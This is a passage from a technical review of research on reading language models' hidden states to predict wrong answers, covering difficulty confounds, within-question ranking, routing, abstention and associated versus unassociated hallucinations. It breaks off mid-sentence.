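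Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's own competence that the text lacks. Their results do show that the probe's signal transfers better than the baseline's, but it is less clear that this signal is specific to the model.

One reason for doubt is that the probe and the baselines use different classifiers as well as different inputs. The probe uses the difference between two averages, a very simple classifier, while the baselines use logistic regression and decision trees. The decision trees had the highest scores on TriviaQA, 0.834 to 0.898, but scored only 0.516 to 0.619 on Notable People, where they did worse than logistic regression for every model. More flexible classifiers seem to pick up more of TriviaQA's peculiarities, so part of the probe's advantage on new data may be due to its simplicity. Applying the difference-of-averages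 method to the OpenAI encoder's output would separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of the input.

A signal that works across datasets could also reflect general question difficulty. A famous person's birth year is probably easier for most models than an obscure person's, and a probe that detected this difference would work on many datasets without using anything peculiar to one model. A more direct test would be to predict one model's errors from another model's hidden states. The signal would be about the questions if this worked as well as using the model's own hidden states, and about the model if it worked much worse, especially on questions that only one of the two models answers correctly.

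Individual cases from Notable People fit the difficulty explanation. For Mistral 7B, the probe gave some of its best scores to questions about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which the model answered correctly. It also gave a very good score to the question about A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, but Mistral got his birth year wrong by ten years. Among the correct answers, those about Jim Carter, a British actor, and David Keith, an American film-maker, had some of the worst scores. A user who relied on the probe would have checked the answers about Carter and Keith and trusted the one about Milne. The researchers interpret the direction as a measure of confidence, partly because questions that led the models to reply "I don't know" lay at its low end.

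The direction learned from trivia questions did not transfer to the mathematics problems in GSM8K, although the hidden states contained some information about success on them. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on GSM8K itself and obtained AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.77 for five models and settings.

### Hard for people or hard for the model

To find out which kind of difficulty hidden states contain, researchers need questions with separate measurements for people and for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The human measurement comes from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the problems together. In its simplest form,

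chance of a correct answer = sigmoid(student's ability − problem's difficulty).

The researchers measured how difficult each problem was for the model by having it attempt the problem several times and recording its success rate. They then trained two linear probes on hidden states from before the answer, one to predict the human difficulty score and the other to predict the success rate. They evaluated the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the problems in exactly the right order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The baseline was a linear model that sees only which words a problem contains and gives more weight to distinctive ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how much it reasons.

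| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

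Human difficulty was easier to predict than the model's own success rate in every case, and the gap grew as GPT-OSS reasoned more. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the model's success becomes harder to predict from its hidden states as it reasons more. But the word baseline's performance declined too, and the probe's lead over it stayed between 0.15 and 0.19 for all five models and settings, so the hidden states improved on the words by about the same amount throughout.

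Some of the decline may come from the labels, because the researchers could run only five attempts per problem with GPT-OSS. With so few attempts, problems of different difficulty can get the same measured success rate, and no probe can put tied problems in the right order. Ties become more common as the model improves, and at the high setting a majority vote over its five answers was right on 84% of the AMC problems. This noise can't explain the whole gap between human and model difficulty, though, because the two Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem and their correlations were still only 0.64.

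The paper's headline figure for this decline should also be read cautiously, because it averages three datasets of very different sizes. When the probes predicted whether the majority answer would be correct, the average AUROC for GPT-OSS fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one. On MATH, the largest dataset, with 5,000 test problems, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. The lowest figure, 0.375, comes from 30 competition problems, of which the model got only one or two wrong.

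Questions that are hard for people are not always hard for the model. As GPT-OSS reasoned more, the correlation between the probe's predictions of its success and the human scores weakened from about 0.65 to 0.45. At all three reasoning settings, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did. The hidden states therefore contain information about this model's chances of success that student results lack. GPT-OSS also wrote longer solutions to problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long solution is weak evidence that the model is likely to fail.

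*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), an earlier study, covers many more models. It trained probes on 60 of them and reached correlations of up to 0.88 for human difficulty on AMC problems and 0.81 on programming problems. The best correlation was 0.58 on GSM8K, where the difficulty scores come from the results of other language models. The paper concludes that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for language models. But the problems differ between these comparisons, as well as the source of the scores. GSM8K contains only school-level word problems, which may differ less in difficulty and so be harder to rank. The later study is better evidence for the contrast because it has both scores for the same AMC problems.

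In the earlier study, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.84 with human difficulty on AMC problems, not far below the 0.88 of a model more than a hundred times larger. A word-based baseline reached 0.72 to 0.74 on AMC problems in the later study, so much of human difficulty must be visible in the wording. These results suggest that a model can represent the kind of problem students find hard without being able to solve it or having any estimate of its own ability.

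Lugoloobi and Russell also followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while they trained it to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its accuracy on a test set rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Probes for human difficulty performed as well as before or better, while probes for GSM8K's scores lost up to half their performance in some layers. GSM8K's scores describe other models and stayed fixed while this one improved, so the decline doesn't show that the model stopped representing how difficult problems are for it.

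In a further experiment, they pushed the model's hidden states along the probe's direction as it wrote. Pushing towards "easy" made its solutions shorter and more accurate. So the direction can affect the model's behaviour, but not necessarily by changing an estimate of difficulty. In their example, the unmodified model repeated a single word until it reached its length limit, so the push may have helped mainly by preventing such failures.

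In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that produce the difficulty signal. They trained a linear probe to predict the difficulty ratings of mathematics problems in the DeepMath dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average prediction rose from 2.7 for problems rated 3 to 9.6 for problems rated 9. In the last layer, four attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) seemed to respond to easy problems and four to hard ones. Weakening the "easy" heads and strengthening the "hard" ones raised the average prediction for problems rated 5 from 5.0 to 6.3, and the opposite change lowered it to 3.2.

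Lee and colleagues also ran a stricter check, with mixed results. They selected heads on one part of the data and measured the effect with a new probe trained on another. When they tried to make hard problems register as easy in Qwen, the selected heads lowered the new probe's prediction by 0.135, but randomly chosen heads lowered it by 0.370. In a DeepSeek model and a Llama model, the selected heads had a clearly larger effect than random ones. The results therefore give stronger support to the claim that difficulty is readable from the hidden states than to the claim that these heads produce it in Qwen. In case studies of single tokens, the probe's difficulty score often disagreed with the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, so the score is not simply another measure of that uncertainty.

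### Choosing a model by predicted difficulty

A detector of difficulty has practical uses even if it can't recognise a false answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes for routing, which means deciding which of several models should answer a question. They had two 7-billion-parameter models and the three settings of GPT-OSS. For each question, their router picked the option with the highest value of

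predicted chance of success − λ × cost,

where λ sets how much the user cares about saving money. No answer exists when the router makes this choice, so it has no use for a falsity detector.

On the MATH test set, GPT-OSS at the high setting got 92.0% of the problems right for $40.00. The router got 92.1% right for $12.56, a saving of about 70%. But the medium setting alone got 91.4% right for $11.78, so most of the saving didn't require a router. A perfect router, which correctly predicted which options would succeed, would have reached 95.7% for about $6.40, so better predictions of each model's success could still improve both accuracy and cost.

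On 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the router matched the high setting's 93.3% accuracy for about a third less money. On GSM8K it did not help, because the cheaper of the two 7-billion-parameter models was already as accurate as any other option. An alternative router that estimated difficulty from a separate text encoder sent 94% of the MATH problems to the most expensive setting and saved almost no money. This result favours hidden states over question text for routing, although the two routers' training also differed.

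### Does a model need to represent correctness?

Small models are a harder test because their hidden states may contain less to find. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (November 2026) tested how much a probe adds to the best prediction from the question alone. Kazei mainly studied Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, and wrote a benchmark of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. The questions fall into three groups: well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ends.

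The test includes obscure facts because, with only well-known facts and recent events, a classifier could predict errors by noticing a year such as 2025 in the question. Qwen correctly answered 62.2% of the questions about well-known facts, 33.3% of those about obscure facts and 19.5% of those about recent events.

Kazei compared the probe with four baselines and credited it only with its improvement over the strongest. One baseline used the words of the question, and another used features such as its length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the question's group, which effectively gave the classifier a person's estimate of the question's difficulty. On all questions, the probe predicted correctness with 82.4% accuracy, against 80.0% for the strongest baseline. The probe was also more accurate on questions about facts from before the cut-off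 (84.8% against 81.8%), but less accurate on the obscure facts alone (80.5% against 83.0%). These differences are no larger than the variation between different divisions of the data. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because its layer could be chosen from 29.

The same hidden states were more useful for predicting whether Qwen would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer. The probe was right 89.4% of the time, 7.4 points above the strongest baseline. To explain the difference, Kazei argues that refusing is something the model does, so the hidden states that produce its first word must contain the decision. Kazei describes correctness as "a relation between output and world", so a model can write "Hartford" without computing whether that answer is right.

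The argument removes a reason to expect every model to contain a correctness signal, but it doesn't show that no model contains one. A model might represent something closely related, such as whether it has retrieved a stored fact or is guessing a plausible name. Training could encourage this if it rewards the model for answering "I don't know" when it lacks the fact.

Results for another model in the study make that possibility hard to dismiss. On two other datasets, Kazei selected equal numbers of questions that a model had answered correctly and incorrectly, and again compared a probe with the strongest baseline. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe led by 24.9 points on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure, and by 21.3 points on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, it led by 4.4 and 9.6 points. Llama refuses far more often, and the labels counted refusals as incorrect,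 but its leads were still 20.8 and 17.7 points when refusals were excluded. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the probe led by only 5.8 points on PopQA for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than Llama. Kazei suggests that the cause is a stage of Llama's training that taught it to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. No experiment has yet varied that stage while keeping the rest of the model the same.

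Even the probe's large leads over the baselines on Llama don't show whether it detected correctness or difficulty. The probe read the hidden state before the answer, so it could succeed by judging the question, like Kirin's teacher, who predicts failure whenever a problem is hard. The baselines on PopQA and TriviaQA used words, lengths and dates, which are poor indicators of how famous a person or place is. A probe that detected the subject's popularity would have beaten them without any information about whether the answer would be true.

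## Can a detector tell right answers from wrong ones when the question is the same?

Detectors can do this to some extent. In most tests that fix the question, probes on hidden states rank correct answers above wrong ones more often than chance, typically in about 65% to 85% of pairs. Question difficulty can't produce this result because it is the same for both answers. A score computed before the model starts writing would tie on every pair. But classifiers that use only the visible text, or scores based on the model's output probabilities, often do about as well. Some probes may also respond to how the model words an answer or how soon it gives one.

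### The measure K

Gekhman and colleagues devised a measure for this comparison. For each question, they collect correct and wrong answers, score them all, and compute

K = (correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-wrong pairs).

They then average K over the questions. K is the same as within-question AUROC, except that a tie counts as a failure.

For example, the table gives four scores for each of six answers to the question about the Volvo B58, all computed from Gemma 2 9B. Output probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens. The length-adjusted version takes the nth root of that product for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers don't score low merely for being long. For P(True), the researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability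 of a reply meaning "correct".

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
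| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. By output probability, "Volvo" outranks every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" outranks none, so K is 3/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" outranks three wrong answers and "Volvo" outranks two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", and counting that tie as half would raise K to 0.6875.

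Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge when a score based on its hidden states has a higher average K than every score based on its outputs. In practice, they compared one probe with the three output scores in the table.

### A thousand answers per question

Their test had about 1,700 questions, each asking for someone's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each question has a single correct answer that is hard to guess. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each answered every question once by always choosing the most probable next token, and 1,000 more times by sampling. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers against the reference, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its grades by hand. Exact matching would have recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question.

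The probe's training also controlled for difficulty. The training set contained one correct and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. Since every question appeared once with each label, learning which questions were hard could not reduce the probe's training errors.

The probe had a higher average K than the best output score for all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average advantage was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so a 40% advantage could mean a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70. Since K can't exceed 1, an average advantage of 57% implies that Gemma's best output score had a K of at most 0.64 on at least one type of question.

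P(True) was the best output score in every case, and Llama's gap is small because P(True) worked well for it. Output probability was at a disadvantage because the wrong answers came from the model's own samples, so they tended to have high probability. This affects P(True) less, which makes it the fairer comparison.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the reference answer to these samples, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those without a correct sample. The share was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the spouse questions had over 200 candidate answers each on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the correct one first.

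### Could popularity or wording explain the ranking?

Output probability alone does not explain the probe's rankings, because it has a lower K and is tiny for answers that never appear in 1,000 samples. The popularity of an answer is harder to rule out, because a probe might learn, for example, that major record labels are usually correct. The researchers removed test questions from the training data and kept the husbands and wives in the two sets apart, but the same label could still be the correct answer to different questions in both. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", which popularity would favour, but this is only one question.

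A more serious concern is that the probe may have learned to favor names written in the dataset's style. Every correct answer in the training data matched the dataset's reference answer and was also the model's preferred answer. The wrong answers came from sampling at a temperature of 2, which makes improbable words much more common. The reference answers that the researchers added to the test are also in the dataset's style, so the probe's preference for that style might explain some of the 9%.

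Choosing among the model's own answers avoids this problem in the test data, but not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer.

| Method of choosing | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sampled answer | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
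| Most common answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest output probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing answers with the probe gave a correct one 2.5 percentage points more often than taking the model's usual answer, a relative gain of 12%, but only 1.4 points more often than choosing by output probability. A correct answer was available for 44.3% of questions, and the probe selected one in just over half of those cases. The comparison leaves out P(True), so the probe's gain over the best output score could be smaller than 1.4 points.

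A larger gap in K did not lead to better choices. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only 1.0 point over its usual answer, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3 points. K counts every pair, including those with wrong answers that are easy to reject, but choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first.

### Removing the question

One way to test for plausibility is to remove the question and see whether the probe still works. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, did this with logic problems. They paired each of 600 sets of premises with one conclusion that follows and one that doesn't, so the premises alone gave no clue to the right verdict. The two conclusions differed by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". They then asked models whether each conclusion follows.

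Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" all 1,200 times, but a linear probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964 on kinds of argument absent from the probe's training data.

Much of that signal came from the conclusions themselves. With the premises removed, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. When the invalid conclusions were made by negation, it reached 0.933 without the premises, so the wording alone often seems to reveal which sentence was altered. When the invalid conclusion instead used the same words as the valid one but swapped their roles, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Plausibility can't explain most of that difference, because the probe needed the premises to distinguish the two conclusions.

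The model's output scores also largely separated valid from invalid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues measured the difference between the scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" just before it answers. This difference had an AUROC of 0.887 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.980 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.989 for the probe on the larger model. Qwen3-0.6B always answered "yes" because "yes" always scored higher, though its lead was usually smaller for invalid conclusions. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

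The researchers conclude that most of what other studies call hidden knowledge is already visible in output probabilities. This conclusion fits Llama's small gap in K better than Gemma's large one. A misplaced cut-off can't lower K, so Gemma's output scores must have ranked the answers badly. The tasks also differ, since checking a short logical argument doesn't require recalling an obscure record label.

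When the models wrote their own conclusions, the visible text was an even stronger baseline. For Qwen3-4B, ten features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, while probes on hidden states reached 0.818. This was because the models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise without looking inside the model. These figures come from comparing answers to different questions, but they show how much a probe could gain from the form of an answer.

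### Two attempts, before either gives an answer

Kirin tested whether a probe can predict which of two attempts at the same question will succeed before the model has stated an answer in either. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The main task was Horizon Logic, a set of artificial puzzles in which the model uses a few facts and rules to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model attempted each puzzle four times.

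In earlier versions of the study, the probe read all the model's reasoning up to its final-answer line. An audit found that 56% of the answers in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe might have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. In Kirin's new test, the probe read only the question and the first 48 tokens of each attempt, and attempts that had already stated an answer were excluded. Two attempts at the same question usually differ within those 48 tokens, so their scores can differ too.

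On an initial set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence, which Kirin measured from the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. But the number of reasoning steps and the prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 harder questions and added six question features to the baseline: length, the number of reasoning steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option is correct.

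| Predictor | Different questions, AUROC | Same question, correct attempt ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Question features and token confidence | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both together | 0.734 | 69% |
| DeBERTa, a language model reading the same text | 0.701 | 72% |

Across questions, the hidden states and the baseline were almost equally good. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, but the 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero. Whether the interval included zero depended on how the software divided the questions for cross-validation. Over 31 random orderings of groups of equal size, the gain varied from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

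Kirin also compared the two predictors on pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. On 73 pairs from 43 questions, the probe ranked the correct attempt higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), while the baseline was close to chance. The probe's figure was 71% in a larger comparison of 237 pairs, in which no probe scored a question from its own training data, and 68% on the initial set of 209 pairs. The probe must therefore have used something other than difficulty.

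Whatever the probe used was also present in the visible text. A simple classifier that gives more weight to distinctive words and letter sequences was right on 75% of the same 73 pairs. On all 237 pairs, it was right on 76% and the probe on 71%. DeBERTa, which Kirin trained on the question and the same 48 tokens, did about as well as the probe. Reading hidden states therefore had no clear advantage over reading the text on this set.

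### Answer timing

The wrong attempt gave its final answer first in 185 of the 237 pairs, or 78%. The probe ranked 76% of those 185 pairs correctly, but only 52% of the remaining 52 pairs. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying towards a wrong answer, and that the first 48 tokens contain signs of this. Almost all the final answers came after those tokens, so the probe could not have detected the timing directly. A rule that always picked the later attempt to answer as the correct one would have been right 78% of the time, more often than the probe.

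Comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove timing as a confound, because timing differs between the two answers. A detector of hurried attempts would fail on a task where the model makes its mistakes slowly. But the 52% figure doesn't prove that this probe detects nothing else. With only 52 pairs, chance could shift the figure by about 14 points in either direction, so a modest signal unrelated to timing is still possible.

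On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, correct and wrong attempts took about equally long to reach an answer, and the probe ranked only 53% of 253 pairs correctly. This is the result to expect if the probe mainly detected timing. But the interval ran from 45% to 61%, so the result is compatible with either no signal or a moderate one. The model also solved about 95% of the problems, which left few wrong attempts to learn from. The result for a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, was similarly uncertain, at 57% of 102 logic pairs with an interval from 46% to 67%.

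### What the probe was useful for

Kirin also tested whether a probe that read the reasoning up to the final-answer line could help a system abstain, or decline to answer when a mistake seems likely. When the system answered only the 70% of cases with the best probe scores, 92.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 88.4% when it chose cases using features such as length and token confidence. Some of this gain may come from differences in difficulty, because the comparison covers different questions and those features don't include the number of reasoning steps.

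The probe that read only 48 tokens did not measurably improve abstention once all four attempts had finished and their answers could be compared. It still provided some information beyond agreement. Of the 1,855 answers that matched every other readable answer to the same question, 36 were wrong, and the probe separated these from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.69.

Kirin trained a probe on complete answers and used it to choose among four answers to each question. It chose correctly for 34 of 39 questions, compared with an average of 23 for random choice. But a simple selector that used only features such as length and the presence of a final-answer line was right for 35. Most of these questions had at least one answer that the grading software could not read, and avoiding unreadable answers was often enough to choose correctly. When Kirin required all four answers to be readable, the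 probe was right for 27 of 32 questions and the simple selector for 24, a difference too small to show which is better.

Another experiment used the probe to abandon weak attempts early. The system started six attempts, kept the two with the best scores after 80 tokens and returned the one that scored better at the end. It solved 45.6% of 180 difficult puzzles, compared with 40.6% when it used the same probe to choose among three finished attempts. The interval for the difference again included zero. Kirin also tried seven ways of pushing the model's hidden states in directions meant to improve its answers, and none did so consistently.

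Because the model runs the same layers repeatedly, a probe could also be tested after each pass, using finished candidate answers from five fields. Choosing at random would select one of the best answers 28% of the time. A probe at the eighth layer did so 40% of the time after one pass, 56% after two and 63% after three, so information about answer quality becomes easier to read as the model processes the text again. These results are limited evidence about falsity, because many of the wrong answers in coding and mathematics were deliberately corrupted correct answers, and probes trained on shuffled labels still scored 33% to 42%. Kirin found no explanation for why those scores were above chance.

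### Programs that pass or fail their tests

Researchers can grade code by running it. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion language models that write code. These models start with partly hidden text and fill in or revise many positions over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed its tests, and compared passing and failing attempts at the same problem.

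The probes used the difference-of-averages method, and their within-problem AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 at each model's best layer. To check whether the probes were reacting to programming style, the researchers also made small changes to working programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", only some of which broke the program. For one model, DiffuCoder-7B, the probe distinguished the broken programs from those that still worked, with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two sets of problems. General differences in style can't explain those results, although a change that breaks a program may also make it look more unusual.

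The model's confidence again did about as well as the probe. In a separate test on DiffuCoder, the probe reached 0.842, and a confidence score based on how concentrated the model's token probabilities were reached 0.838. This test had only 19 problems with five attempts each, which gives at most 114 pairs of a passing and a failing program, so the 0.004 gap amounts to less than one pair. Miglani and colleagues also picked the best layer using the same scores they reported, which favours the probe. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary language model that writes one token at a time, confidence did better than the probe, at 0.703 against 0.677.

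Pushing DiffuCoder's hidden states in the "passing" direction did not improve its code. The model solved 15 of 30 tasks without the push, 14 with it, and 5 when pushed in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that one general direction is too crude, because each broken program needs a different repair.

### Several answers to one prompt

In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues trained a detector to separate good and bad answers to the same prompt. The detector, CLAP, is a small neural network that reads the hidden states of every layer at the end of an answer. They tested it on five language models and three sets of questions, using eight or ten sampled answers to each prompt plus the model's usual one.

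Training data mattered far more than the detector's design. For Llama-7B, adding the sampled answers to the training data raised CLAP's average AUROC on new sampled answers from 0.743 to 0.899. The same change raised a linear probe on the last layer from 0.758 to 0.888, only about 0.01 below CLAP, which has a more complex design. Training on several answers to each prompt favors features that vary between answers, much as training on Gekhman and colleagues' matched pairs does.

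But these AUROCs pool answers to different prompts, so they don't hold difficulty fixed. Sampling also made many errors easier to recognise. Llama-7B's error rate on TriviaQA rose from 43% for its usual answers to 77% for sampled ones. Across the three question sets, the AUROC of a score based only on output probabilities rose from 0.690 on usual answers to 0.843 on sampled ones. Many of the additional errors were probably text to which the model assigned low probability.

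Suresh and colleagues then used CLAP to decide when to replace an answer. The models' usual answers were right 42.1% of the time on average. DoLa, an alternative method of generating text, was right 49.1% of the time, and using it only when CLAP flagged the usual answer raised accuracy to 53.8%. A detector that measured only difficulty might achieve a similar gain by keeping the usual answers to easy questions and using DoLa on hard ones.

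The abstention results are harder to explain by the question alone. When the system declined to answer every time CLAP flagged its usual answer, it declined 51.5% of the time. When it instead tried a second answer using DoLa, and declined only if CLAP flagged that one too, the rate fell to 27.0%, while accuracy on the remaining answers changed little, from 67.6% to 65.7%. A detector that depended only on the question would have flagged both answers equally often, so CLAP's score must change with the answer. That change could reflect the style of DoLa's text as well as its accuracy.

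### Is the remaining signal falsity?

Kirin's early probe probably isn't detecting whether the answer is right. At the 48-token mark the model has not answered yet, so the probe would have to predict the answer and compare it with the correct option. Kirin trained another probe to predict which option each attempt would choose. On 155 attempts that turned out wrong, this second probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option the attempt went on to give only 17.4% of the time. When two attempts at the same question ended in different options, its predictions matched each attempt's own choice 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A linear probe could therefore read the correct option from the hidden states, but not the coming answer. The comparison requires both, so hurry or some other feature of the attempt more likely explains the early probe's result.

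The evidence for measuring falsehood is stronger for probes that read finished answers. However, the results on code concern wrong answers rather than false statements. The logic problems are closer to a test of falsity, because their valid and invalid conclusions share the same words, so the probe has to use the relation between the conclusion and the premises.

In another test, Villuri and colleagues made the right and wrong answers equally plausible. They described an ant's moves on a grid and gave a final position that was either correct or taken from another ant's path. The positions alone gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance. With the moves included, the probe reached 0.704 for paths of two or three moves, against 0.587 for the model's output scores. For paths of four to six moves, which the model could barely track, the probe fell to 0.581. The false positions were just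 as false on the longer paths, so the probe seems to detect a conflict between an answer and what the model has computed. Such a detector can separate two answers to the same question, but only when the question is easy enough for the model to compute part of the solution.

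## Do detectors respond to familiar subjects instead of true answers?

Detectors do respond to familiar subjects to a considerable extent. If a model has learned a lot about a person, its hidden states look much the same whether it recalls a true fact about that person or a false one that it strongly associates with the name. Detectors miss many errors of this kind, but they catch most of the errors a model makes when it has little to recall. Some detectors can still find errors about subjects the model knows well, so familiarity doesn't fully explain what they detect.

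### How a model recalls a fact

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in three steps, based on earlier research by Geva and colleagues. In the early layers, the model adds information it has learned about Obama to the hidden states for his name. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last word of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the birthplace, and the model writes "Honolulu".

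Obama's name also often appears near "Chicago" in text, so a model may learn a strong association between the two. This association leads to a true answer if the question is where Obama taught law and a false one if the question is where he was born. (Cheang and colleagues use the city where Obama studied as their true case, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, not Chicago.) In both cases, the model adds information to its representation of Obama's name, passes that information along the same route and extracts a city it links closely to him. A detector that responds to strong recall would rate both answers as likely to be true.

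The process is different for someone who rarely appears in the model's training data. When asked where Brenda Johnston was born, the model may write "Portland" because it is a plausible city. The model has little information about Johnston to carry forward, and a detector could detect that lack of information.

### Two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts that asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They marked each answer as correct or wrong, then blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

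JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = sum of P × log(P / M).

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the blocking, and M is their average. The result is 0 if the blocking changes nothing and 1 (with base-2 logarithms) if it moves all the probability from one token to another.

The researchers used the average change for correct answers as their cut-off. They called wrong answers above it associated hallucinations, because these depended heavily on the name, and called the rest unassociated hallucinations. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's counts were similar.

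They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers for training and 200 of each for testing. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
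| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

On unassociated errors, page views did almost as well as the probes, even though they use no information from inside the model. A probe could therefore get most of its score on these errors by detecting how well known a person is. On associated errors, page views were useless and the best probe reached only 0.69. A method that checks whether five sampled answers agree reached 0.62.

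The hidden states showed the same pattern. At the last token in layer 25, the states for unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity to one another of about 0.5. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.) For correct answers and associated errors, the similarity was about 0.2, and the two groups largely overlapped. Cheang and colleagues suggest that the prompts' shared wording dominates the states for unassociated errors because so little information about the subject reaches them.

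Training a model to refuse has the same problem. Researchers taught Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. It then declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. But it also declined 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish between these two groups. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, Llama declined only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

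### How a pooled score hides the problem

Associated errors made up 1,406 of Llama's 8,787 errors, or 16%. With illustrative AUROCs of 0.60 for associated errors and 0.90 for unassociated ones, a detector's pooled AUROC would be
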